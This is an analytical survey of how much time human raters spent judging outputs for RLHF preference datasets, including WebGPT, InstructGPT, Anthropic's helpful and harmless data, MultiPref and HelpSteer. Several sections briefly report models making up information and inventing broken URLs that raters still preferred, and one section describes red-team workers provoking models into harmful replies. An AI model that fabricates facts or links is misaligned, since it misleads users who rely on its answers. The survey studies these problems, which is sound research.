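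For ELI5-style questions, the best evidence is indirect. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields, such as biology and law, to compare answers and explain their choices. The specialists said they spent 15 to 30 minutes per question, although the answers averaged only about 100 words and had no references to read. Reading the question and both answers takes about a minute at normal speed, so they spent almost all of the time thinking, doing any research and writing an explanation of about 170 words.

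Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 comments from WebGPT raters. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations, and the WebGPT raters in 20 of their comments. According to Xu and colleagues, WebGPT raters generally judged accuracy by looking for support in the references. One rater objected that an answer called pi bonds (a type of chemical bond) the weakest, when its sources said only that they were weaker than sigma bonds. A specialist, by contrast, rejected a claim about blood thinners because the drugs do not break down clots.

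The gap of 36 to 20 probably exaggerates the difference in how closely the two groups checked. The specialists' form included an explicit question about factual errors, whereas WebGPT's comments were optional and much shorter. The two groups also judged different questions and different models. Still, the comments show that raters who relied on references found different kinds of error from specialists who relied on their own knowledge.

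It is also unclear how much a model trained on the raters' choices learns from their attention to support. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on the public WebGPT comparisons that correctly predicted raters' choices 61.5% of the time. When they used it to train a language model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the improvement in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. Their models were much smaller than OpenAI's largest, which may have learned more from the same data.

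Researchers still use the dataset. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) scores a chatbot's answers to 100 questions by their similarity to the higher-rated WebGPT answers. A chatbot can therefore gain credit for repeating a false claim from a WebGPT answer.

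## InstructGPT: ranking four to nine answers at once

In the projects described so far, raters judged two outputs at a time. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked four to nine at once, which makes "time per comparison" hard to define. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-3 was trained to carry out many kinds of written requests, such as writing stories, summarizing text, listing ideas and answering questions. About 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model came from OpenAI's customers, and contractors wrote the rest.

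Neither the paper nor its appendices report how long raters spent on each task or comparison, and the rating instructions they include set no time limit. The times in this section are therefore inferred, except for one read from a timer in a screenshot.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them for how well they agreed with the researchers on rankings, recognized sensitive content and answered delicate prompts. The published criteria did not include speed, although speed had been a criterion in the Reddit project.

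### The task

Raters first assessed each output for a prompt separately, scoring its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about it. The paper lists eleven of these questions, including whether the output failed to follow the instruction, made up information, contained violence or gave harmful advice. The list changed during the project, and a screenshot of the interface shows only eight.

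Raters then ranked all the outputs from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged them to tie outputs that seemed about equally good, and left tied pairs out of the reward model's training data.

Before ranking four outputs, a rater gave 4 scores and up to 44 yes-or-no answers. For nine outputs, this rose to 9 scores and up to 99 answers. Raters could skip a prompt if the request was very unclear, and OpenAI generally told them to skip it if they lacked the expertise. This probably removed some of the tasks that would have taken longest to check.

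### How one ranking becomes 36 comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K outputs shows which output the rater prefers in every possible pair, and the number of pairs is:

K × (K − 1) / 2

Four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Suppose that a task takes ten minutes, a hypothetical figure. The time per comparison then depends heavily on how many outputs there were:

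| Outputs ranked | Pairs | Seconds per pair | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 100 | 150 |
| 5 | 10 | 60 | 120 |
| 6 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| 7 | 21 | 29 | 86 |
| 8 | 28 | 21 | 75 |
| 9 | 36 | 17 | 67 |

Part of the drop is real, since a rater with nine outputs and ten minutes has less time for each. But the time per pair would fall even if the rater took just as much care. At 150 seconds per output, nine outputs take 22.5 minutes, and dividing by 36 gives 37.5 seconds per pair, compared with 100 seconds for four outputs. In general:

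time per pair = 2 × time per output / (K − 1)

Nobody made 36 separate judgments, so a figure of 17 seconds per pair is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. Sorting nine outputs two at a time takes at most 19 well-chosen comparisons, which determine the other 17 results. Time per output is the fairer measure, because the rater has to read each output once, however many pairs it appears in. It is still imperfect because the rater also has to read the prompt, and longer lists are harder to rank.

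As with the overlapping pairs of book summaries, one misreading can spoil several comparisons. Misreading one of nine answers can affect up to 8 of the 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem when training the reward model. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging over them, so a ranking of nine answers counts about as much in training as a ranking of four, despite having six times as many pairs.

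The number of comparisons in the dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much work the raters did. The reward model's training set has 33,207 prompts, which could give anywhere from about 199,000 pairs, if raters ranked four outputs for every prompt, to about 1.2 million, if they ranked nine. Ouyang and colleagues say only that there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. Ranking five outputs gives exactly ten pairs, but they do not report how often raters ranked each number of outputs.

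### An upper limit from the total hours

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 51,094 prompts, including those they set aside for validation. If contractors had done nothing else, the average ranking task would have taken:

20,000 × 60 / 51,094 = 23.5 minutes

The true average must have been lower, because the contractors also wrote prompts and example answers, sorted prompts by type and evaluated the finished models. The total may also include work on later versions. If ranking took half of the hours, the average task took just under 12 minutes, so the ten minutes in the table is plausible. The half is a guess, because OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

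The upper limit of 23.5 minutes allows 5.9 minutes per output for a list of four and 2.6 minutes for a list of nine. WebGPT's raters spent about five minutes per answer, including time on the references.

The screenshot of the interface shows a running clock that reads "Total time: 05:39", with the rater on page 3 of 11. This is evidence that the software measured time and displayed it to whoever was rating. The reading is a poor guide to how long tasks took because it comes from one unfinished task. The rater may also have been a researcher rather than a contractor, since both used the interface, and someone may have left the page open while preparing the screenshot.

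### Minimum reading time

The minimum reading time gives a lower limit. The prompts in the reward model's training set averaged 199 tokens, or about 149 words. The paper does not give the length of the models' outputs, but it does give the length of the example answers that contractors wrote. For customers' prompts, these averaged 88 tokens, or about 66 words. If the models' outputs were equally long, reading the prompt and every output once takes:

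(149 + 4 × 66) / 238 = 1.7 minutes for four outputs

(149 + 9 × 66) / 238 = 3.1 minutes for nine outputs

Per pair, that is 17 seconds for four outputs and only 5 seconds for nine.

These figures are probably too low, because the models tended to write more than the contractors. For one prompt in the paper, about the "anxiety lump" people feel under stress, the contractor wrote about 45 words and InstructGPT wrote 99. If the models' answers were typically twice as long as the contractors', the minimum rises to 2.8 minutes for four answers and 5.6 minutes for nine.

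Individual tasks varied far more than this. Half of the prompts had 64 tokens (about 48 words) or fewer, and half of the contractors' answers to customers' prompts had 39 tokens (about 29 words) or fewer. A task with a 64-token prompt and four 39-token outputs takes 41 seconds to read. The longest prompt, at 2,032 tokens, takes more than six minutes alone. An average over all tasks would therefore describe few of them well.

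By the same calculation, a rater who made the 36 comparisons separately, rereading the prompt and both outputs each time, would spend 42.5 minutes reading, compared with 3.1 minutes when ranking all the outputs together.

Ten minutes may not be enough for nine outputs. Reading takes at least 3.1 minutes, and 99 yes-or-no answers at three seconds each take about another five. That leaves less than two minutes for nine scores, the ranking and any checking. With four outputs, the same assumptions leave about six minutes. A rater could save time by answering most of the questions at a glance, since few outputs contain violence or insult a protected group. It is harder to judge quickly whether an output contains made-up information.

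### Agreement

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test. Its members produced no training data and agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

Surprisingly, the unscreened group agreed more, and the paper doesn't explain why. The two groups may have judged different outputs, or the unscreened group may have judged after the instructions became clearer. The result is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of skill or care, though it doesn't show that screening makes raters worse.

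The 72.6% agreement rate is close to those for the Reddit summaries (72%) and WebGPT (73%), but this may be a coincidence. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain how they counted ties, which raters could use. A ranking also includes easy pairs, such as the best output against the worst. If the rate covers all pairs, it would be higher than a rate for only pairs of similar quality. Because OpenAI usually paid for only one rater per comparison, the rates must come from a subset of the data.

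### Helpfulness first, then truthfulness

How long a rater spends checking an answer also depends on how much weight the instructions give to truthfulness. For the training data, OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed this and put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues write that these two are what they really care about, but that putting them first in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request.

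The reward model therefore learned from raters who had less reason to spend time checking facts than those who later evaluated the finished models. Only the instructions for the later evaluations are available in detail. The paper's online repository, OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), links to the full guidelines for those evaluations but to none for the training data.

Even the later instructions, as printed in the paper, don't tell raters to look anything up. They say outputs should avoid "clearly false information about the world", such as the claim that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison, which many raters would recognize as false without checking. They also let raters prefer a slightly less truthful output if it is much more helpful and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

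Some answers can be checked against the prompt alone. Contractors classed 19.4% of the reward model's training prompts as "closed domain", meaning that the answer should use only information the user supplied. One such prompt in the paper, written by a contractor, includes a news report that weekly unemployment claims rose from 866,000 to 870,000. The same contractor's example answer gives the first figure as 860,000. Anyone who reread the report could find this mistake in seconds, but it appears in the published paper.

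The contractor's answer about the anxiety lump contains a mistake that is harder to find. The contractor wrote that the vagus nerve makes the heart beat faster and stops digestion, when it mainly slows the heart and promotes digestion. Rereading the prompt would not reveal this, so a rater would have to know some physiology or look it up. Both answers are examples, not rankings, but their writers came from the same pool of contractors as the raters and had no time pressure from eight other outputs.

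Raters took truth into account during training. On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Part of this improvement came from the example answers, so it doesn't measure the effect of the rankings alone. These are also the tasks on which raters could most easily spot made-up information.

The models also learned to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began by saying that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters can notice a cautious tone on a first reading, but they need to know the subject to judge whether the caution is justified.

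*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) describes a task "partially derived" from OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations. Raters see two responses and mark their preference on a scale from 1 to 8, so each task gives one comparison and the time per comparison is unambiguous. If the topic is unfamiliar, they should do "some light research" or skip the task. Lambert sets no time limit and asks raters to choose whichever answer they personally find more useful. Unlike OpenAI's instructions, Lambert's do not mention truthfulness.

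## Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues

Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts and judged the replies during a live conversation, whereas InstructGPT's raters judged finished answers to prompts that customers had usually written. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues used these comparisons to train an assistant, and other researchers have since reused the dataset widely. The paper doesn't report the time per comparison. The best available evidence comes from a companion paper, which gives a completion rate, and from two later studies in which new raters judged pairs from the same dataset.

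### One conversation, about four comparisons

A worker typed a message asking for help with any text-based task. The model produced two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one and marked how strong the preference was. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, with another message and another pair of replies. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Anthropic collected data on harm in a separate version of the task. Workers tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming, and picked the more harmful reply at each step. Anthropic trained the reward model to give the picked reply the lower score.

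The data came in three batches:

| Models in use | Helpful comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models updated weekly | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

In the "best of several" batch, the model usually wrote 16 replies to each message, and an earlier reward model selected the ones that workers saw. At four comparisons per conversation, the 162,000 comparisons correspond to about 40,000 conversations. Workers also spent time on pairs that are not in these totals, because Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

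### Writing and waiting

The time a worker spent on one turn of the conversation has four parts:

time per turn = writing a message + waiting for the replies + reading them + choosing

The time between one message and the next includes waiting for replies, reading them, choosing one and writing the next message, but only reading and choosing count as judging time. Waiting times varied. Workers told Anthropic that the models in the "best of several" batch were slower, and Anthropic raised the pay for those tasks. Reading and writing also overlap, since a worker may plan the next message while reading a reply. In the last batch, workers hired through Upwork could also rewrite a reply, and Bai and colleagues stored the new version as preferred to the original. Fewer than 10% of the comparisons in that batch came from these rewrites, but for those the worker's time went into editing.

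The design saved reading time. The worker had written half of the conversation and already read the other half, so each comparison required reading only two new replies. The raters of book summaries also saved time by reading a passage once for three comparisons.

### An upper limit from the red-team tasks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the red-team work in more detail. The 324 workers, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, held 38,961 conversations in sets of five. They wrote a short plan of attack before each conversation and rated its success afterwards. The public data include a code for each worker but no times.

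Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 per set. The fee alone would reveal little, but Ganguli and colleagues also found that workers could complete at least two sets an hour. A typical set therefore took at most 30 minutes:

30 / 5 = 6 minutes per conversation

6 / 4 = 1.5 minutes per turn

The second line assumes four turns, the number Anthropic asked for. Most conversations had between one and four, so the average was probably lower, which would make the limit per turn higher. Bai and colleagues collected 42,000 red-team comparisons with their initial model, and Ganguli and colleagues list 17,739 conversations with nearly the same kind of model. If these are the same conversations, each produced about 2.4 comparisons on average, which raises the limit to 2.5 minutes per comparison. The two counts match only approximately, because Ganguli and colleagues kept collecting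 data after Bai and colleagues published.

These limits include time spent writing messages and waiting for replies. If a worker takes 30 seconds to write a message and waits 10 seconds for the replies, both of which are guesses, a 1.5-minute turn leaves 50 seconds for judging and a 2.5-minute turn leaves 110. A faster worker who completed three sets an hour, at four turns per conversation, would have 20 seconds.

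Some workers hurried. Ganguli and colleagues found people using templates, such as asking for an insulting term that starts with a given letter and refers to a given group, then changing the letter and the group. They note that Mechanical Turk encourages this because workers earn more by finishing more tasks. Templates mainly save time on writing, so these workers may not have rushed their choices too, though they had the same reason to. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the conversations, so a few people's habits could affect much of the data.

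Neither paper gives a fee or a completion rate for the helpful conversations, so no similar limit can be calculated for them. Bai and colleagues write only that they tried to pay all workers significantly more than California's minimum wage.

### Speed, fact-checking and broken links

OpenAI had selected its Reddit raters partly for speed and agreement with researchers. Bai and colleagues selected workers for how well they wrote, expecting that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. They spot-checked the writing but did not screen workers on how carefully they compared replies.

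For most tasks, Bai and colleagues relied on about 30 regular workers, roughly half from Mechanical Turk, who earned a fee per task, and half from Upwork, where Anthropic could easily pay by the hour. In a given week, the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of this group's comparisons. Since the two halves were similar in size, the average Mechanical Turk worker produced about four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker. Mechanical Turk workers also chose to take on more work, so this ratio doesn't measure speed, but Bai and colleagues write that the pay structure also "incentivized quicker conversations". Most of the dataset therefore came from people who earned more per hour if they finished sooner.

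An extended page of written instructions for the helpful task warned workers that the assistant often made up facts, websites and statistics, and asked them to check claims that referred to something specific. It also explained that the assistant had no internet access and that workers should be very suspicious of any link. Yet Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking. They report that workers often preferred replies containing URLs that did not work, and describe such URLs as probably one of the simplest possible lies to debunk.

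Opening a link takes a few seconds, so lack of time can't fully explain these choices. Some workers may never have tried the links, and others may have found them dead but liked the rest of the reply better. Bai and colleagues do not report how often workers chose a reply with a broken link, or whether the rejected reply also had one. Whatever the reason, a reward model trained on such choices is unlikely to learn to penalize invented addresses.

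For the red-team task, Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether workers knew enough to judge replies to requests such as how to build a bomb. A worker can see in seconds that a reply offers instructions, but needs expertise to tell whether they would work, and therefore how harmful they are.

### Agreement

Anthropic's researchers and the workers agreed on about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons, a rate Bai and colleagues call poor. The standard error is about 2.7 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between this rate and the 72% to 77% in OpenAI's projects.

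Haste is only one possible cause. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set. Pairs in the "best of several" batch had been filtered for quality, which probably made the two replies harder to tell apart. The researchers had also largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

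When Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's comparisons, workers who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. A careful worker could therefore look unreliable because they asked ambitious questions.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, provide a useful comparison. They trained 33 graduate students for an hour and had two of them judge each of 720 pairs from the dataset, half helpful and half harmless. The two students gave the same answer 59% of the time, but they could also choose neither reply, which lowers the rate. Their other figures make it possible to remove the ties. Students chose neither reply in 20% of judgments, and in 22% of pairs exactly one of the two did so. Both must therefore have chosen neither in about 9% of pairs:

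0.20 − 0.22 / 2 = 0.09

That leaves 69% of pairs in which both students picked a reply, and they picked the same one in 50%:

0.50 / 0.69 = 72%

This equals the agreement rate among raters of Reddit summaries, so agreement on pairs from Anthropic's dataset is not always as low as 63%. Removing ties raises the students' agreement rate somewhat, because it also removes many of the hardest pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev do not report how long the students took.

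### Logged times from professional raters

The first of the two timed studies, *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), comes from an Amazon project to predict how individual raters will choose. In it, 32 professional annotators judged pairs from Anthropic's dataset while software recorded their mouse and keyboard activity. The researchers sampled 700 conversations from the helpful half and 700 from the harmless half. Each half had 21 raters, who judged 100 pairs each, giving 2,100 logged times per half. Ten raters worked on both halves.

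After judging, raters watched a replay of their own session and explained their reasoning aloud:

| Seconds per pair | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judging, median | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Judging, mean | 57.4 | 56.2 |
| Explaining aloud, median | 209.8 | 280.6 |
| Explaining aloud, mean | 275.3 | 308.5 |

The judging times run from opening an item to the last click on a rating, so they include reading the conversation. He and colleagues removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. Like the idle timers in commercial tools, this can also exclude silent reading, because an average reader takes 30 seconds to read 119 words. The interface revealed the text in stages, which probably prompted more activity and reduced this problem, but the true times may still be somewhat longer than the reported ones.

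The explanations took about five times as long as the judgments on average. Raters gave them after choosing, with the replay in view, so the time spent explaining doesn't measure how long raters thought before they chose. The explanations helped a language model predict the same rater's later choices, but adding the activity logs to a rater's past choices lowered prediction accuracy from 48.9% to 45.7% on harmless pairs and from 50.1% to 49.2% on helpful ones. He and colleagues suggest that clicks and pauses are only indirectly related to what a rater values.

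### What raters read and what they skip

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had participants read blurred text that became legible only under the mouse pointer. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs, all from the helpful half of Anthropic's dataset. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and each person judged ten pairs, so every pair had three readers.

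An average item had 84 words of conversation, 142 in the chosen reply and 130 in the rejected one. The minimum reading time is:

(84 + 142 + 130) / 238 = 1.5 minutes, or 90 seconds

He and colleagues logged a mean of 57 seconds for helpful pairs. If their pairs were as long as these, raters would have had to read about 370 words a minute and choose instantly. He and colleagues do not publish the lengths, and de Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of items, so either set may have the longer pairs. But many raters probably did not read everything, unless the professionals' pairs were much shorter or a good deal of silent reading went unlogged.

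PreferRead supports this explanation. Participants seldom skipped words at the start of a reply but skipped more as they read on, especially in the reply they rejected. De Langis and colleagues suggest that readers often recognize the worse reply early and stop there. Stopping early saves time, and readers who covered less of the text did not disagree significantly more. However, an error in the last sentences of a reply is less likely to affect the choice.

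In 54% of trials, participants returned to a part of the item they had already left. They went back to the reply they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the rejected reply in 25.4% and to the conversation in 26.1%. Returns to the conversation were therefore about as common as returns to the rejected reply, although the paper's abstract describes returns to the conversation as rare. Among participants who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen reply last, perhaps to confirm the choice.

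Raters who disagreed spent longer on the replies than raters who agreed, averaging 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two replies, but rereading in general was more common among raters who agreed. The most likely explanation is that difficult pairs make people both slower and less consistent, so these results aren't evidence that giving raters more time would lower agreement.

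De Langis and colleagues do not report the time per pair, but the reading speeds allow an estimate. The two replies in an average item took 86 to 92 seconds to read if those speeds apply to every word, or 47 to 51 seconds if they apply only to the roughly 55% of words on which the pointer rested long enough to count as reading. Reading the conversation and choosing a reply took additional time. Several participants in a pilot study said that using the pointer slows people down.

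### Can the later times stand in for the original ones?

Both studies used pairs from Anthropic's dataset, and de Langis and colleagues adapted the original instructions. The times are therefore a reasonable guide to how long people spend on texts of this kind, but a less reliable estimate of how long the original workers spent.

Some differences suggest that the original workers were faster. They already knew the conversation, which saves about 21 seconds at normal reading speed on an average item in PreferRead. Most earned a fee per task, and nobody was going to play back their session and ask them to explain it. But the Prolific participants also had some reason to hurry, since each received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. Reading ten pairs once at normal speed takes 13 to 15 minutes, so someone who read every word would have earned at most about $14 an hour, even before counting the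 tutorial.

Other differences, however, suggest that the original workers took longer than He and colleagues' raters. The original workers needed to understand the chosen reply well enough to answer it, and they may have been trying to solve a real problem of their own. He and colleagues' raters trained on ten practice items and then judged 100 pairs each, in batches of ten with optional breaks. This practice probably made them quicker than newcomers.

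An original helpful comparison plausibly took about a minute, excluding writing and waiting, but there is no log from the original project to confirm this. For red-team comparisons, the completion rate sets a separate limit, and 48 seconds is well within it.

The later raters also often disagreed with the original workers. Those in PreferRead chose the same reply 59% of the time. Raters in the study by He and colleagues called 31% of helpful pairs and 44% of harmless pairs equal, although the dataset contains only pairs where the original worker expressed more than the weakest preference. Someone who did not write the conversation may care less about the difference between two replies and so spend less time looking for it.

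The estimate needs adjusting for length before it is applied to later commercial datasets. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reports that the company's own collection of over a million comparisons had more conversation turns and longer texts, on average, than the open datasets of the time, including Anthropic's.

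## Open preference datasets that log or report rating time

MultiPref includes almost 42,000 logged rating times, from four raters for each of its 10,461 pairs of outputs. The public versions of OpenAI's Reddit and WebGPT comparisons don't include how long each judgment took, and neither do Anthropic's red-team conversations.

Two of the four raters had a graduate degree in a relevant field, and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues report that 227 people took part, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, report 189, recruited through Prolific. The average rater therefore judged roughly 180 to 220 pairs, which is enough to settle into a routine.

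Kaufmann and colleagues used only the order of the times, so their results concern relative speed, not minutes per pair. Text length gives a rough idea of how long the reading takes. In 94% of the pairs, neither text has more than 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. Two texts of that length take about 6.5 minutes to read at 238 words a minute, and a typical pair is presumably much shorter.

### Do faster choices mean stronger preferences?

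Kaufmann and colleagues found that MultiPref's times were no more useful than random numbers as a sign of how strongly raters felt. Their method works with better information. On artificial data with simulated response times, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. When they replaced MultiPref's times with a measure of how far the four raters agreed, the score on RewardBench 2 rose to 55.6%, three points above ordinary training. The problem therefore lies in the times or in the assumption that they reflect how strongly raters felt.

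Kaufmann and colleagues also calculated how closely the times follow text length and agreement, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Time and text length, within one rater's work | +0.47 |
| Time and agreement, all raters together | −0.05 |
| Time and agreement, within one rater's work | −0.08 |
| The same, among texts of similar length | −0.05 |

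If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation r can be turned into a more intuitive figure. Take two judgments by the same rater at random. The chance that the one with the longer texts also took more time is:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π = 1/2 + arcsin(0.47) / π = 66%

By the same formula, the pair with more agreement is judged faster only about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

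The extra annotation work may be to blame for these weak links, but another possible cause is that agreement among raters is a poor measure of how strongly each of them felt. The researchers calculated it from the votes for and against the chosen output:

agreement = (clear votes for − clear votes against + 0.5 × (slight votes for − slight votes against)) / 4

If two raters clearly prefer A and the other two clearly prefer B, the result is 0, the same as if all four had called the pair a tie. But raters with clear preferences might each decide in seconds, while raters who cannot choose might take minutes.

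Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which output was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs, leaving aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In 11% of all pairs, each output had at least one rater who clearly preferred it.

Most of the disagreements seem to be about taste. Zhang and colleagues classified a sample by cause, allowing more than one cause per disagreement, and found that 38% involved the amount of detail, 20% the formatting and 14% an error in an output. For one prompt, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. More time wouldn't settle which of those is better, but it might help raters catch errors, which Zhang and colleagues note can be hard to detect during annotation.

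### Did the raters skim long texts?

Kaufmann and colleagues tentatively suggest that some raters skimmed. Their results changed little whether they sorted the pairs by length into 2 to 32 groups or didn't sort them at all. If longer texts reliably took longer to judge, grouping should have made the times more informative.

The correlation of +0.47 makes the extreme version of this idea unlikely, because raters spent more time on longer texts. It doesn't rule out partial skimming, since someone who reads half of every text also takes longer on the long ones. The grouping result may also have a technical cause. The method learns from rating time by ranking comparisons within a group, which requires at least two. With 32 length groups, 42% of comparisons had no partner, so the method used ordinary training for them, which ignores time.

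A better test would measure how much time each extra word adds. A person who reads everything at 238 words a minute needs about 25 more seconds for 100 extra words. If MultiPref's raters typically added 10 seconds for every 100 extra words, most of them were probably skimming. The logged times and the texts are enough to run this test.

Another result may be a sign that haste lowered quality. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked times across all raters together, the reward model predicted unseen MultiPref choices less well than when they used random numbers instead of times. Habitually fast raters may have made poor choices that the method wrongly treated as strong preferences. The researchers also suggest another explanation, that the method wrongly treated choices between long texts as weak preferences, so the result is only weak evidence that fast raters chose poorly.

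### Seven minutes for a plain choice

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, logged times for two versions of the same task. In the plain version, raters only chose the better of two answers. In the full version, they first highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, from a list of 20 for liked passages and 19 for disliked ones. They then chose an answer and briefly explained the choice.

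GPT-4.1 wrote deliberately hard questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered each question twice with the document as input, and four people annotated the answers.

The plain choice took 419 seconds and the full version took 455, which is 36 seconds (9%) longer. Both figures exclude times more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the data). If the middle half ran from 300 to 500 seconds with a median of 400, for example, the rule would remove times under 100 seconds or over 700. This removes times inflated by breaks, but it can also remove an item on which someone spent 12 minutes checking the document.

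Seven minutes is more than seven times the mean that He and colleagues logged for pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Longer texts explain much of the gap. Raters highlighted about 415 words per answer, so unless many highlights overlapped, two answers had at least 830 words between them:

830 words / 238 words a minute = 3.5 minutes, or 209 seconds

That leaves 210 seconds for the question, the rest of the answers, the document and the choice. A rater could find a sentence in a Yelp review in that time, but could not read a research paper, since even a short one of 5,000 words takes 21 minutes to read.

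### Why the extra work added only 9%

A full annotation of two answers contained about 10 highlights and 40 ticked reasons. If raters had added these after deciding which answer they preferred, they would have had 36 seconds for about 50 actions, or 0.7 seconds each. That is implausibly fast, so raters probably did most of the marking during the reading and thinking they also needed to do just to choose an answer.

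CH-Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation. In either version, raters had to read a difficult question and two long answers carefully and work out what they liked and disliked. Once they had noticed a weak paragraph, marking it took only a moment. The researchers also cite earlier work in which asking people to make their reasons explicit added little effort.

The comparison is weaker because it is unclear from the description of the timing whether the same people did both versions, or whether both versions used the same pairs. If the plain version went to slower raters or involved harder pairs, the marking actually adds more than 36 seconds.

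The 9% also depends on how long the basic task takes. Adding 36 seconds to a 57-second judgment would make it 63% longer. How raters give their reasons matters too. In He and colleagues' study, raters who explained their choices aloud spent about five times as long explaining as judging.

Agreement was about the same as in quicker projects. All four annotators judged a shared set of 100 items, and their choices had a kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If raters chose each side about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and the agreement rate is:

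0.5 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 73.5%

The rates were 72% for Reddit summaries and 73% for WebGPT. The extra minutes may still have helped, because both answers in each pair came from the same model and were probably hard to tell apart.

CH-Wang and colleagues also give a much lower time per training pair, which is easy to misread. For each disliked passage, a model rewrote the answer, and the researchers treated the new version as better than the old one. With 4.7 disliked passages per answer, a full annotation yields about 10.4 training pairs, including the one that the rater actually compared:

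455 seconds / 10.4 = 44 seconds per training pair

Nobody compared most of these pairs, so 44 seconds isn't the time it takes to judge one. The researchers warn against simply counting pairs. The rewritten pairs seem useful for training, since the resulting model earned an Elo rating of 1,634 from human judges, compared with 1,465 for a model trained on the plain choices. That 169-point lead corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, but the uncertainty is large enough that a lead of only 4 points would also fit the data.

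### HelpSteer: estimates from text length

NVIDIA's documentation for its HelpSteer datasets describes hiring, instructions and quality control in detail, but not how long raters took. Rating time can't be worked out from pay either, because *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes the original dataset, gives no pay rates and states only that the contractor Scale AI set them by project, skills and local cost of living. The length of the texts is the best remaining basis for an estimate.

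The second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 people in the United States, hired through Scale AI. The third, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is larger and harder. It drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering work experience for code.

Both papers give lengths in characters. Assuming six characters per English word, including the space, an average comparison takes this long to read at 238 words a minute:

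| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3, general | HelpSteer3, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in the conversation | 713 | 2,545 | 3,343 |
| Characters in both outputs | 2,985 | 3,468 | 4,202 |
| Words in total | 616 | 1,002 | 1,258 |
| Minimum reading time, minutes | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The HelpSteer2 texts are already nearly twice as long as the 300 to 350 words per pair that de Langis and colleagues gave their participants. The estimate for code is the least reliable, because people don't read code at the same speed as prose. The table leaves out HelpSteer3's questions in other languages, since six Chinese characters hold far more than one word.

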